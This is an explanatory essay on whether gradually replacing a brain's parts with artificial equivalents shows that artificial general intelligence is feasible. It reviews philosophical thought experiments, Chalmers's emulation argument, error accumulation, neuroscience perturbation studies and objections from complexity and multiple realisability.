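# Whole-brain emulation by piecemeal replacement, and whether it shows that artificial general intelligence is feasible

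## What is the replacement argument?

The replacement argument uses a thought experiment to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is possible. AGI commonly means an artificial system that can do the range of intellectual work a typical human can do. In the thought experiment, a surgeon replaces one small part of a person's brain with an artificial part that does the same job, then replaces the next part, and so on until no living brain tissue remains. If the person can still talk, calculate and learn at every stage, the fully replaced brain is an artificial system with human abilities, and so meets the definition of AGI. Anyone who accepts that all the replacements could succeed therefore seems to have accepted that AGI is possible.

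"Possible" can mean that the laws of nature permit such a system, regardless of the resources required, or that people could build one with resources and technology they can realistically expect to have. The argument gives far more support to the first claim, though it is easy to assume that the second follows from the first.

### Neurons, regions and a few terms

A brain is largely a network of cells called neurons. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (1995), uses a round figure of about a hundred billion of them. When the signals a neuron receives from other neurons add up in the right way, it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike down a long fibre called an axon. The axon ends at synapses, the junctions with other cells. Most synapses have a tiny gap, which the signal crosses as a chemical. A substitute for even one neuron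 therefore has to handle both electrical and chemical signals.

Different regions of neurons do partly different jobs. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, described the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, as the best understood major part of the human nervous system. About 100 million light-sensitive cells feed layers of other neurons, which average the signals over smaller and larger patches and detect spots, lines and motion. A million output cells then send the results down the optic nerve, each sending about ten a second. An engineer who wanted to replace a retina would therefore have something close to a specification for each fibre, which nobody has for most of the brain.

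Brains also change as they work. Connections strengthen, weaken, form and vanish with experience and after injury. Neuroscientists call this capacity plasticity, and much of what a person learns lies in these changes. A part that copied a neuron perfectly but then stayed fixed would soon be a poor substitute. For the argument to work, each replacement must be a *functional equivalent*, a part that gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs and history, and that changes in the same ways through learning.

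A *whole-brain emulation* is an artificial system that reproduces a particular brain's internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail, and therefore its behaviour. A *simulation* has to match only the behaviour. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec imagines a wearable computer that observes its owner for years and learns to predict every response, until it can fool the owner's friends on the telephone. That computer would be a simulation of its owner, and its internal workings need not resemble a brain's.

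There are two main routes to an emulation. *Piecemeal replacement* swaps the brain's parts one after another while the rest keeps running. *Scan-and-copy* maps a brain, usually a preserved and sliced one, and builds the emulation from the map. Moravec describes a version of each in the same essay. His scan-and-copy version uses a single high-resolution scan without surgery, and he offers it to readers who are squeamish about the operation.

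### What the thought experiment was first for

The thought experiment of gradually replacing a brain came out of a dispute about meaning. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that no program is sufficient by itself for thinking, and that a machine could think only if it had internal causal powers equivalent to those of a brain. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn replied in the same issue of the journal. He imagined integrated-circuit chips replacing more and more of your brain cells, each chip with the same input-output function as the cell it replaced. On Searle's view, he wrote, you would probably go on speaking exactly as you do now, but at some point you would stop meaning anything by it. Pylyshyn found this astonishing and meant it as an objection to the idea that meaning depends on what a system is made of rather than how it functions.

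Arnold Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain*, a piece of philosophical fiction from 1981, is instead a reductio of the view that patterns of neural firing are enough for experience, regardless of their causes and connections. Scientists keep a dying man's brain in a nutrient bath and give it pleasant experiences by making its neurons fire in the right patterns. After an accident splits the brain in two, they decide that the halves need not touch or even exchange signals, because a device can give each half the impulses it would have received from the other. Centuries later, every neuron has its own bath and its own attendant, who replaces it when it wears out with another neuron of the same kind rather than a chip. One attendant then reasons that if only the firings matter, a single neuron of each type firing once would be enough for every experience anyone could have, and any ordinary brain already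 contains those firings. This conclusion undermines the physiological theory that started the project.

It also shows that a replacement part's outputs must depend on its inputs. A device that plays back recorded impulses would give the right outputs only while events matched those during the recording. If someone asked the brain an unexpected question, the playback would continue unchanged. Such a device is therefore not a functional equivalent, and a brain built from such devices could not do any intellectual work.

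Cuda (1985), in *Against Neural Chauvinism*, sided with Pylyshyn against the idea that only neurons can support a mind. He imagines replacing the neurons of a man named Fred with homunculi, or tiny people. Each homunculus keeps track of the state its neuron would have been in and calls it out to the others. Fred carries on with his daily life between operations. After about a trillion operations, none of the original matter of his brain remains, and only the homunculi at the edges still interact with real neurons.

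Moravec's version, from his book *Mind Children* (1988), is the one with the most engineering in it. Moravec retells it in *After Life*. The patient lies awake while a robot surgeon rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain. The instruments map the chemistry of the first few millimetres and record the pulses passing among the neurons. With these measurements, and a thorough prior understanding of how human brains are wired, the surgeon writes a program that models the top layer, feeds it the same inputs as the tissue, and tunes it until the two sets of outputs almost coincide. Now the patient gets a button. While the patient holds it down, electrodes override the tissue and put the program's output in its place; on release the tissue takes over again. There should be no difference to feel. Once the patient is content, the surgeon makes the connection permanent,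 removes the idle cells and moves down to the next layer. (In *Dualism Through Reductionism* the unit is a clump of about 100 neurons, and tiny relays do the switching.)

Moravec was certain that intelligent machines would overtake people, and he saw replacement as a way to survive and keep up with them. Moving a living brain into a robot body would not help, because the brain would keep its own limits. So he defended "pattern identity", the thesis that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, regardless of the material that carries it. In his scenario, the computer beside the operating table already has enough power to be a human equivalent and lacks only a program.

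None of these writers was trying to show that AGI is feasible. Pylyshyn and Cuda were arguing about what a mind can be made from, Zuboff about experience, and Moravec about personal survival. They all stipulated that the substitute parts would work, which was fair for their purposes. A philosopher who asks whether a silicon brain would mean anything by its words can safely assume perfect silicon. But anyone who offers the same story as evidence about what can be built is assuming the point in dispute.

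### Chalmers's emulation argument

An argument aimed squarely at artificial intelligence came later, and it does not go part by part. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human, which is near enough to AGI. His emulation argument runs:

(i) The human brain is a machine.

(ii) Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.

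(iii) If people emulate it, there will be AI.

(iv) So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

To support (i), he appeals to biology and physics. Every organ looks like a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways, and he sees no reason to make an exception of the brain. Even Searle agreed on this point, granting in Scientific American (1990) that humans are machines of a special biological kind and that, for all anyone knows, a thinking machine could consist of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. But he denied that running a program could be enough to make a machine think.

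Chalmers gives two arguments for (ii). The first is that a simulation can follow microphysical processes as closely as one likes, so simulating a machine's microphysics is enough to emulate the machine. The second is that people keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no apparent limit to the progress. If the first argument holds, it shows only that an emulation could exist, because it puts no bound on the computing power required, and simulating every particle in a brain might take more than anyone will ever have. The second argument is an extrapolation, but it does bear on what people will be able to do, and it is the only support for the words "before long".

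Premise (iii) is nearly true by definition. Chalmers counts something as an emulation if it simulates another system's internal processes in enough detail to replicate the approximate patterns of that system's behaviour, and for this argument he measures intelligence only by behaviour and dispositions to behave. He can therefore set aside the worry, raised by Searle and the philosopher Ned Block, that a system could behave like a person and still lack understanding or consciousness.

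Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries, a period he chose to be conservative compared with the decades that enthusiasts were forecasting. In 2010 he guessed that human-level AI within three decades would be a surprise, but that its arrival before 2100 was somewhat more likely than not. These timescales are his own judgements and do not follow from the argument's premises.

A "defeater" is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising a capacity they have to create further intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a ban on the research and a lack of interest in it. The definition has to be narrow, because if anything that prevented AI counted as a defeater, the conclusion would be almost trivially true. But Chalmers concedes in a footnote that the boundary is blurry. A shortage of resources might count as an unfavourable circumstance,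 which would make it a defeater and leave the argument intact, or it might mean that people never had the capacity, which would make premise (ii) false. This ambiguity matters a great deal for the question of feasibility. Suppose an emulation would cost more than the world produces in a century. Two readers who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about whether the argument had succeeded and a defeater had intervened, or the argument had failed.

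Chalmers also answers critics who deny that a computer could do what a brain does. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems in mathematics, that humans surpass any machine; Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose held that no computational machine could emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that an artificial system need not be a classical computer. If brains exploit some non-algorithmic quantum process, as Penrose believes, then people might build devices that exploit it too. The conclusion then still holds, but engineers need a new kind of hardware, and progress in ordinary computing no longer counts as progress towards it. Chalmers considers strong dualism the most important remaining objection. This is the view that something non-physical helps to steer behaviour and cannot be emulated. He thinks there is little evidence for it but does not regard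 the matter as entirely settled.

### The piecemeal version

The replacement argument reaches a similar conclusion by smaller steps. It has four premises:

1. The brain is a finite system of interacting parts.
2. Each part has an artificial functional equivalent.
3. Swapping all the parts for their equivalents preserves the working of the whole.
4. A system that works like a human brain is an AGI.

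A definition in Chalmers's 1995 paper makes the first premise more precise. Specifying a system's *functional organisation* means giving a set of components, the possible states of each, the rules that determine the system's outputs, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on outside inputs and the previous states of all the components. The specification doesn't include what the components are made of. A brain has a functional organisation at many levels of detail. The coarsest might have just two components, the left and right hemispheres. The argument needs a level fine enough to determine how the person would behave, and Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably enough. If the brain's other cells, the glia, turn out to matter, they are components too, and the surgeon also has to replace them.

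The design of a substitute depends on the stage of the process. Chalmers's first chip is surrounded by living cells, so it needs tiny transducers to convert electrical signals and chemical ions into digital form and to convert the chip's results back. When a neighboring neuron is also replaced, the two chips can communicate over an ordinary digital link, without transducers between them. As the artificial region grows, only the chips along its border still have to interact with biochemistry. At the end, the system still has a body, with transducers for the senses and the muscles.

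The third premise extends the argument from the parts to the whole by a form of mathematical induction. Let B₀ be the original brain and Bₖ the brain after k of its n parts have been swapped. If Bₖ₊₁ works as B₀ did whenever Bₖ does, then Bₙ, which contains no living part, also works as B₀ did. This step is valid only if "works as B₀ did" means a strict match, or if small errors do not accumulate across swaps.

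Premise 4 looks like the safest, but it needs two qualifications. First, the replacement has to be complete. Chalmers stipulated in 2010 that a person with a brain implant as part of their cognitive system already counts as artificial. On that usage, a single implant in one patient would be enough for human-level AI, and the claim would no longer be interesting. Second, the replacement has to preserve the original's activity and memories as well as its connections, and the original has to be a healthy adult brain. Two brains can have the same wiring while one is awake and the other asleep, and for Chalmers they match only if their parts are also in corresponding states.

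The piecemeal form makes the argument easier to test. Premise (ii) of the emulation argument is one large claim about a whole human brain, and nobody can check it directly until an emulation exists. Premise 2 of the piecemeal argument consists of many small claims, each about one part, and some of these can be tested now. For example, surgeons already fit cochlear implants, which do part of the inner ear's job by stimulating the auditory nerve. Each small claim can also be checked by comparing the replacement with the original tissue, as Moravec's button does. When a device fails this test, engineers learn which part they have not yet understood. They also do not need a theory of intelligence, only an account of what each piece of tissue does for its neighbours, although Moravec did give his surgeon a comprehensive understanding of neural architecture.

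Piecemeal replacement has a practical drawback that scan-and-copy avoids. A half-replaced brain has a long border between living and artificial parts, and every connection across that border needs an interface that works in both directions inside a living head. Piecemeal replacement could easily be the better argument that AGI is feasible while being a less practical way to build it.

### In principle and in practice

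Every one of the four premises has two readings, and the distance between them varies.

| Premise | Possible in principle | Feasible in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Finite system of interacting parts | Law-governed parts and their interactions account for everything the brain does | Researchers can find out which parts matter and measure how they interact |
| 2. An equivalent for each part | The laws of nature allow some artificial device to match each part, learning included | Engineers can design, make and fit such devices in the numbers required, at a bearable cost |
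| 3. The whole keeps working | A brain of perfect equivalents would do what the original did | A brain copes with imperfect parts, and the patient survives the operations |
| 4. The result is an AGI | A complete working replacement has the abilities of the person | The finished system runs fast enough and long enough to do useful work |

The thought experiment cannot establish even what the middle column requires. Chalmers, whose 1995 paper uses neuron-by-neuron replacement to argue that consciousness would survive the change, distinguishes logical possibility, where a description contains no contradiction, from empirical possibility, where the laws of nature allow the thing described. A reader who finds no contradiction in the story of Moravec's surgeon has shown at most that the replacement is logically possible. The story assumes that a device made of another material can match a neuron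 in every respect that affects behaviour, but whether one can is a question for physics and chemistry.

Even if physics allows an equivalent for every neuron, it doesn't follow that anyone knows how to specify one, let alone manufacture it. The procedure could also take too long. At one swap a second, around the clock, replacing a hundred billion neurons would take about 3,200 years. Replacing them in Moravec's clumps of 100 would reduce that to about 32 years, but each substitute would have to reproduce the joint behaviour of 100 cells. Using many instruments in parallel would reduce the time further, but the patient would have to tolerate many operations at once. These practical difficulties don't affect the argument that replacement is possible in principle, which doesn't depend on how long it takes.

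If surgeons one day replaced a patient's whole brain with artificial parts and the patient went back to work, that would show that artificial general intelligence is possible in principle, at least for anyone who judges intelligence by what a system can do. A failed implant would not show that it is impossible, since the fault may lie with the device, the surgery or the state of knowledge at the time.

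## If every part works, does the whole brain keep working?

If the artificial parts are exact equivalents, the brain carries on exactly as before, and the proof is short. Treat the brain as a set of parts that act in small time steps. Each part has an internal state and receives inputs from the other parts and from the outside world. A fixed rule F gives its output and its state at the next step:

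(output, state) at step t + 1 = F(input, state) at step t

A substitute is exactly equivalent to the original part if it follows the same rule. Its states can be charges in a chip rather than chemicals in a cell, as long as each one corresponds to a state of the original.

Suppose a surgeon swaps one part and starts the substitute in the state the original had reached. At that moment, every state and signal in the brain is the same as it would have been without the operation. If the brain also receives the same sights and sounds, every part produces the output and next state it would have produced anyway, so everything still matches one step later and, by the same reasoning, at every step after that. The second swap therefore starts from a brain that is behaving exactly as the original would have, so the same proof applies to it and to each later swap, up to the last part.

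The same reasoning works without time steps, for a brain that changes continuously, if its present state and inputs determine what happens next. It also works when the parts behave randomly, if each substitute has the same probability of each output as the original and chance events in one part are independent of those in the others. The whole brain then has the same probability of each possible course of activity.

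The conditions are strict, though. A chip that gives the right output five milliseconds late does not follow F. If a substitute starts without the old part's memories, the proof fails at the first step. "Input" must also include everything that reaches the part and affects it, even things nobody has thought to measure.

### The heap objection

This induction resembles the sorites paradox. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so repeating the step implies that a single grain is a heap. A critic can say that the replacement argument makes the same mistake. Replacing one neuron makes no noticeable difference, but the differences from replacing a hundred billion might add up and ruin the mind. Similarly, a piano that goes flat by a hundredth of a semitone a day never sounds different from the day before, but after a year it is more than three semitones flat.

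The proof survives this objection because it relies on there being no difference, rather than on anyone failing to notice one. If A follows the same course as B, and B the same course as C, then A follows the same course as C, however long the chain. The same reasoning fails for "sounds the same as", because differences too small to hear can add up to one that is audible.

But the reply works only if each replacement is exactly equivalent to the original tissue. Any device that people build will differ slightly from the tissue it replaces, and any test has limited precision, so small errors could add up over a real series of operations, much as they do with the piano. Moravec's button lets the patient compare each program with the layer of tissue it is about to replace, so a patient could approve every layer and still end up very different from the person they were before surgery. The remedy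 is to compare every stage with records from before the first operation, as a tuner checks a piano against a tuning fork rather than against how it sounded yesterday.

The argument for AGI also allows for some drift. A patient who ended up with a different sense of humour or a somewhat worse memory would still have the range of abilities of a typical human. The argument requires only that small errors stay small enough to preserve that range.

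### How errors grow

Brains are full of loops, in which a part's output travels through other parts and comes back as input. Suppose an artificial part adds a constant error e to a signal, and the rest of the brain returns a fraction g of whatever error it receives. After one trip round the loop the signal is off by e + ge, after two by e + ge + g²e, and so on. The total settles at the value x for which x = e + gx, which gives

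x = e/(1 − g)

The steady error is 2e at g = 0.5 and 20e at g = 0.95, and it grows without bound as g approaches 1. At g = 1 or above, the error keeps growing until something outside the formula stops it. A loop can also reduce an error. At g = −0.5, for example, the steady error is two thirds of e.

Strong loops make a device hard to test. At g = 0.95, the error takes 13 trips round the loop to reach half its final size, so a brief test would underestimate the final error. The device may also change g itself. If it amplifies signals 1% too much, g rises from 0.95 to about 0.96 and the multiplier rises from 20 to nearly 25.

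Errors from different parts can also add up. Suppose 100 parts all feed into one total, and each throws it off by 1%. If the errors are independent, with some too high and others too low, they partly cancel. Their typical sum then grows with the square root of the number of parts, to about 10%. If the errors are all in the same direction, they sum to 100%. This is a particular concern for manufactured parts, because chips of one design share its faults. A small bias common to every chip could do more harm than much larger random errors.

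The effect of a 1% error, however, depends on what the 1% is a percentage of. If each of the 100 parts supplies a hundredth of the total and errs by 1% of its own share, the total is off by only 0.1% when the errors are independent and 1% when they align. If a hundred billion parts contribute equally and each is 1% too strong, the total is still only 1% too strong, so a huge number of parts does not by itself make the whole fail.

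All these sums assume that effects are proportional to causes, which is often false in a brain. A neuron has a threshold, so an input just below it may do nothing while a slightly stronger one produces an extra spike. Firing rates have a ceiling, which stops errors from growing forever. Signals take time to travel around a loop, so a correction can arrive late and cause an oscillation. We can't calculate the brain's sensitivity to errors from these formulas, but experimenters can disturb a living brain slightly and watch what happens.

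### One extra spike

In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) studied the effect of a single added spike, about the smallest disturbance available. They recorded from inside neurons in the barrel cortex of rats, which processes touch from the whiskers, and found that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to. If each of those produced 28 more, and so on, the fifth round would contain over 17 million spikes. Activity in a rat's cortex does not grow like this every time a neuron fires an extra spike, so something must cancel most of the additional spikes.

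From this amplification, London and colleagues calculated that a neuron's voltage must fluctuate by about 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts independently of outside stimuli. They concluded that cortex probably relies mainly on a rate code, in which the number of spikes over a period carries the information and their exact timing matters little. Neurons could instead use large, fast voltage jumps that stand out above the noise, but such jumps were very rare in the recordings.

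Later experiments on mice gave different results for how far one neuron's effect spreads. In *The Effect of Single Pyramidal Neuron Firing*, Meyer, Golshani and Smirnakis (2018) made single neurons in the visual cortex fire bursts of 12 to 15 spikes. Fewer than 1% of the neighbours within about 200 micrometres responded reliably, although the population's overall activity rose slightly. In the preprint *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2025) used light to add a few spikes to single neurons in awake, resting mice. Firing rose in about 15% of the other neurons they recorded and fell in under 1%.

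Both results could be right. Meyer's method reliably detects a neighbour only if it fires an extra spike in roughly 40% or more of trials, whereas Ribeiro's team compared averages over 100 or more trials and could detect much rarer responses. Their 15% needs some caution, because the statistical cutoff would flag about 2.5% of neurons by chance, and the analysis kept only 54 of the 193 neurons the team tried to stimulate, mostly because the others did not respond well enough.

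Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. *Efficient coding in biophysically realistic excitatory-inhibitory spiking networks* cites experiments in which stimulating one neuron in the visual cortex made nearby neurons with similar preferences fire less. The results may differ because Ribeiro's mice were resting, while *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex* notes that the animals in earlier work of this kind were looking at visual stimuli. If the response depends on what the animal is doing, g in the loop formula is not a constant, and a device that is harmless in a quiet room might be harmful on a busy street.

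Ribeiro's results are also reassuring because the response grew more slowly than in the linear sums. It grew roughly as the number of added spikes raised to the power 0.28, so doubling the added spikes increased it by only about a fifth. The response faded soon after the stimulation stopped, and the neighbours' firing stayed as variable as usual.

In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* (2020), Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues trained mice to lick a spout when light activated neurons in their barrel cortex. The mice began to detect the stimulus when it activated about 14 neurons, and their performance levelled off at about 37. Suppression in the surrounding network rose to match the number of activated neurons, which is the kind of cancellation that London's figure of 28 seems to require.

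One faulty artificial neuron would therefore usually go unnoticed, but a few dozen misfiring together might be noticed. Even a single neuron can sometimes have a detectable effect. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* cites experiments in which stimulating a single neuron in the motor cortex moved a rat's whisker, and others in which a single neuron in the barrel cortex had a weak but measurable effect on behaviour.

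### The same behaviour, with different spikes

Requiring the artificial brain to reproduce the original's spikes exactly would set a standard that a living brain would probably fail too. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (2019), Nolte, Reimann and colleagues built a detailed computer model of a piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved its complete state and restarted it twice, changing only the random numbers that drove its biological noise. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages in the two runs had diverged by more than half of the maximum they would reach. Most of this divergence came from the synapses, which often fail to release neurotransmitter when a spike arrives.

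The team then fixed the random numbers, which made the model fully deterministic, and added one spike to one neuron. The activity again ended up completely different. The same happened when they injected a tiny current that at first shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds. If real cortex behaves like this model, a substitute neuron with a timing error of that size would eventually change the whole pattern of spikes, but so would the ordinary failures of the original neuron's synapses.

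The pattern of activity can change completely while the brain keeps working. Nolte and colleagues fed their model of the cortex recordings from a living animal's thalamus, which relays sensory information, made as the animal's whiskers moved. Some neurons fired at almost the same millisecond in every run. Most of them needed their connections with the rest of the cortex to do this, even though the same connections scrambled the activity when there was no stimulus.

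Simpler models show how an error can spread while leaving the overall activity almost unchanged. In the networks studied in *Reservoirs of Stability* (2011), deleting one spike changes the detailed pattern of firing from then on, but one extra spike elsewhere immediately restores the total number of spikes. *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* describes a model that represents a stimulus stably, although its individual spikes vary greatly, because it has far more neurons than quantities to represent.

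The sensible target is therefore for the artificial brain to respond in the ways the original might have, and about as often, given the same situation and history. Because the brain is already noisy, engineers can tolerate some random error. In Nolte's model, added random voltage fluctuations had to exceed about 1 millivolt before they made two runs diverge faster than the synapses already did. Electrical noise below that level in a chip would make little difference. This tolerance applies only to random errors, because noise does not remove a consistent bias, such as a neuron always firing 5% too often.

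Some parts of the brain leave much less room for error. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from a middle layer of the barrel cortex while mice actively felt objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes fell within millisecond-scale windows after a touch, and the number of spikes often varied as little from touch to touch as is mathematically possible. A substitute for those cells would have to time its spikes to within about a millisecond.

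Matching the ordinary statistics of firing is also not enough. In *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits* (2024), Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf varied how abruptly model neurons launch their spikes. This hardly changed the rate or irregularity of firing, but it drastically changed the network's stability. Small disturbances grew almost continuously and through many neurons at once when spikes began gradually, but only in brief bursts involving a few neurons when spikes began abruptly. When spikes were abrupt enough, the disturbances died away. An engineer who tuned a chip to match the original's firing rates could therefore end up with a brain that reacts quite differently to disturbances.

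Researchers can test this by deliberately disturbing the substitute and comparing its response with the tissue's. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) recommend such checks for emulations, along with tests of behaviour in a real or simulated body. They note that the field still has no standard criteria.

### Where to cut

The proof works for any division of the brain into parts, as long as the list of each part's inputs and outputs is complete. How hard it is to complete the list depends on where the engineer draws the boundary. For a single neuron, the list includes about a thousand incoming synapses (the average in Nolte's model), the spikes the neuron sends, and the substances it exchanges with adjacent cells. For a circuit of many neurons, the signals between those neurons are internal, and the engineer can handle them in any way that gives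 the right results at the boundary. Larger parts also have less surface relative to their volume. Doubling the side of a cube of tissue gives eight times the volume but only four times the surface. A substitute for a whole region might have to match little more than the signals on the long fibres that enter and leave it and the chemicals that cross its surface.

A larger part is harder to replace because the engineer must reproduce the joint behaviour of thousands or millions of cells, including any memories they hold, and has fewer places to check the work. A mistake deep inside the part might affect its output only in circumstances that nobody tested.

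Wherever the boundary lies, replacing a part loses any influence that crosses it unrecorded. Zanichelli and colleagues list many possible influences besides spikes and synapses, including hormones, signalling molecules that diffuse through the tissue, ion concentrations, and the glial cells that surround neurons. Electric fields also reach beyond the cells that produce them. Researchers don't yet know which of these a faithful emulation has to include. A chip without the right sensors won't respond to a hormone that affected the old cell, and the neighbouring living cells will no longer receive whatever the old cell released.

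The essay *Is the mind a program?* argues that a description of the brain in terms of spikes alone is not *causally closed*, meaning that you can't predict its future from its past without details it omits. One of the essay's examples is ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. Outside cells, ATP breaks down into adenosine, which reduces firing and seems to be a main cause of sleepiness. An artificial neuron that ran on electricity could copy every spike of the original and still leave its neighbours with too little adenosine.

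One commenter replied that leaving out ATP might only remove a source of error, and that if ATP was useful, extra code could probably replace it. The essay's author answered that there are so many such mechanisms that at least one is likely to matter. Neither had measurements to settle the point, and the essay is about whether a simulation would have the same conscious experience as the brain, which may be a stricter standard than whether it would work. For the third premise, an omitted influence matters only if losing it changes the brain's behavior by more than that behavior normally varies. Experimenters can test influences one at a time by blocking each one or holding it constant in living tissue. If adenosine turned out to be essential, the engineer would have to add it to the list and build a part that released it.

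### Learning as part of the job

Learning doesn't require a separate proof. A part's state includes the strengths of its connections and the list of cells it connects to, since both change with experience, and the rule F specifies how they change. An exact equivalent therefore learns what the original would have.

Learning makes F much harder to measure. Some changes in a connection take seconds and others take weeks, and many depend on chemical signals from elsewhere in the brain. A test lasting an afternoon could not distinguish a chip that will learn properly from one that has only copied the neuron's current behaviour. Observing the original neuron for longer would help only up to a point because, as Zanichelli and colleagues note, passive recordings are often not enough to determine a model's settings.

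Learning can also change how much an error matters. The mice in Dalgleish's experiment needed fewer active neurons to detect the stimulus after more training, so a fault too small to notice one month might be noticeable the next. While most of the brain is still alive, it can adapt to a flawed part and hide the flaw. If the surgeon later replaces the tissue that adapted, the new parts must reproduce that adaptation, or the fault will reappear long after the operation that caused it.

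## Can anything other than a living neuron do a neuron's job?

The proof that the whole brain keeps working assumes that each substitute follows the same rule F as the part it replaces. Premise 2 is that some artificial device can do this. The argument that such a device is possible in principle applies Chalmers's point about microphysics to a single cell. A neuron consists of water, salts, fats, proteins and other ordinary molecules. The known equations for such matter appear to be computable, meaning that a computer with enough time and memory can calculate its behaviour to any required precision. Biologists have found nothing in living cells that violates those equations. A program could therefore calculate what a neuron would send to its neighbours, and a device that ran the program quickly enough, with suitable sensors and outlets on its surface, would be functionally equivalent to the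 neuron.

This doesn't quite amount to a proof, because physicists have no complete theory of nature and nobody has solved the equations for every molecule in a cell. But the argument depends only on the physics of warm, wet matter, which is very well tested. The argument is weaker on whether a computer could do the calculations "quickly enough". A computer that takes an hour to calculate each millisecond of a neuron's activity can't replace the neuron in a working brain, however accurate its results.

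Penrose disputes the step from physics to computation. He holds that mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no algorithm could establish, so brains must use some physical process that no computer can calculate. He expects a future theory of quantum mechanics to describe this process, and he and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have suggested that it takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. If he is right, no programmed chip can replace a neuron, and engineers would need the new kind of hardware that Chalmers allowed for. The proposal depends heavily on the argument about mathematicians, which many logicians reject, and nobody has yet observed a non-computable process in a neuron.

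### The argument from complexity

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a stronger conclusion without any new physics. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) argues that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. The computer scientist William Rapaport sets out the argument and replies to it in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). In outline it runs:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
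2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. No mathematical model can predict the behaviour of a complex system in the way this requires.
4. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense. Averaging a complex system's behaviour over space and time loses information about it, and what it does next depends on more than the last step or two. They claim that even an approximate model of such a system must fail, because its results will deviate exponentially from reality, and they compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine.

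Rapaport's main reply is that AGI requires something functionally equivalent to human intelligence, which doesn't require recreating a human brain. People vary widely in their abilities, and an artificial system only has to fall somewhere in that range. He also distinguishes what is logically impossible from what nobody currently knows how to do. Landgrebe and Smith say they are proving a logical impossibility, like Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But they offer a survey of existing methods that fail, which shows only that nobody currently knows how to model such systems. To rule out new mathematics, they appeal partly to the authority of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

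The distinction between the two meanings seems right, and it is enough to reject the word "impossible". The reply about function helps the replacement argument less than it helps AGI research in general, because a programmer can ignore the brain and look for another route to intelligence, but Moravec's surgeon has to replace the tissue removed. Landgrebe and Smith write that nobody can model even the well-studied visual pathway well enough to engineer replacements for its neurons. Rapaport answers that AGI doesn't need such replacements, but the replacement argument does need them.

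A better answer is that if living cortex behaves like the model cortex of Nolte and colleagues, which soon diverged from its own earlier run, exponential deviation can't rule out a substitute without also ruling out the original. Dependence on the past isn't a problem in principle either, because a part's state includes the traces its history has left. The remaining difficulty is the practical one of finding and measuring those traces.

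### What neurons do besides firing

The philosopher Rosa Cao raises a different problem, about materials. Many philosophers believe that mental states are multiply realisable, meaning that many distinct physical kinds can realise a single mental kind, such as pain (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Multiple Realizability*). Hilary Putnam thought in 1967 that this was overwhelmingly probable. Cao's *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) argues that it is much less likely than it seemed then. She agrees with functionalists that what matters about a part is what it does. But the more a part does, the fewer materials can do it, and neuroscientists have found over the past forty years that the parts of a brain do a great deal besides producing spikes.

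Nitric oxide, for example, is a gas that diffuses through tissue, so it can affect cells that have no synapse with the cell that released it. Cao cites experiments in which nitric oxide changed how readily other neurons fired, and others in which it carried signals from blood vessels to axons. Neurons also respond to guanosine, in addition to ATP and adenosine, and guanosine's effects only partly overlap with adenosine's.

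Other cells also take part. Astrocytes, which are star-shaped glial cells, help regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including the startle response. Han and colleagues (2013), whom Cao cites, grafted human glial progenitor cells into the forebrains of mice and found that the adult animals learned better. Replacing only the neurons would leave behind living cells that normally exchange chemical signals with neurons, and Cao points out that neurons cannot survive without glia.

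Her most distinctive claim is that evolution has entangled the brain's signalling with its metabolism. ATP is both a fuel and a signal. Lactate, long regarded as a waste product, also acts as a signal. Dopamine is involved in learning from reward and in the control of thought, and it also regulates blood flow in the cortex. Some patients who take dopamine-replacing drugs for Parkinson's disease, which mainly affects movement, develop a gambling problem. An engineer who wanted to reproduce only one of dopamine's effects would have to separate functions that are combined in the brain.

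It is uncertain even which part should be replaced. Cao notes that a stretch of dendrite, one of the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, can produce local spikes that trigger neurotransmitter release nearby but rarely affect the cell body. For some purposes, the unit that needs an equivalent may therefore be the dendrite rather than the whole neuron. Her account of a part's function, like the rule F, includes its timing and the ways it changes itself.

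For these reasons, she doubts that another material could have a brain's functional organisation. Her extreme example is a green brain. Colour has no role in thinking, but probably no set of green materials could do everything brain tissue does, so a green functional duplicate is probably impossible under the laws of nature. Her argument concerns only whether another material could have the same organisation, so it is compatible with Chalmers's view that the same organisation would bring the same experience. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, contrasts her position with that of Ned Block, who thinks biology contributes something to the mind beyond its function.

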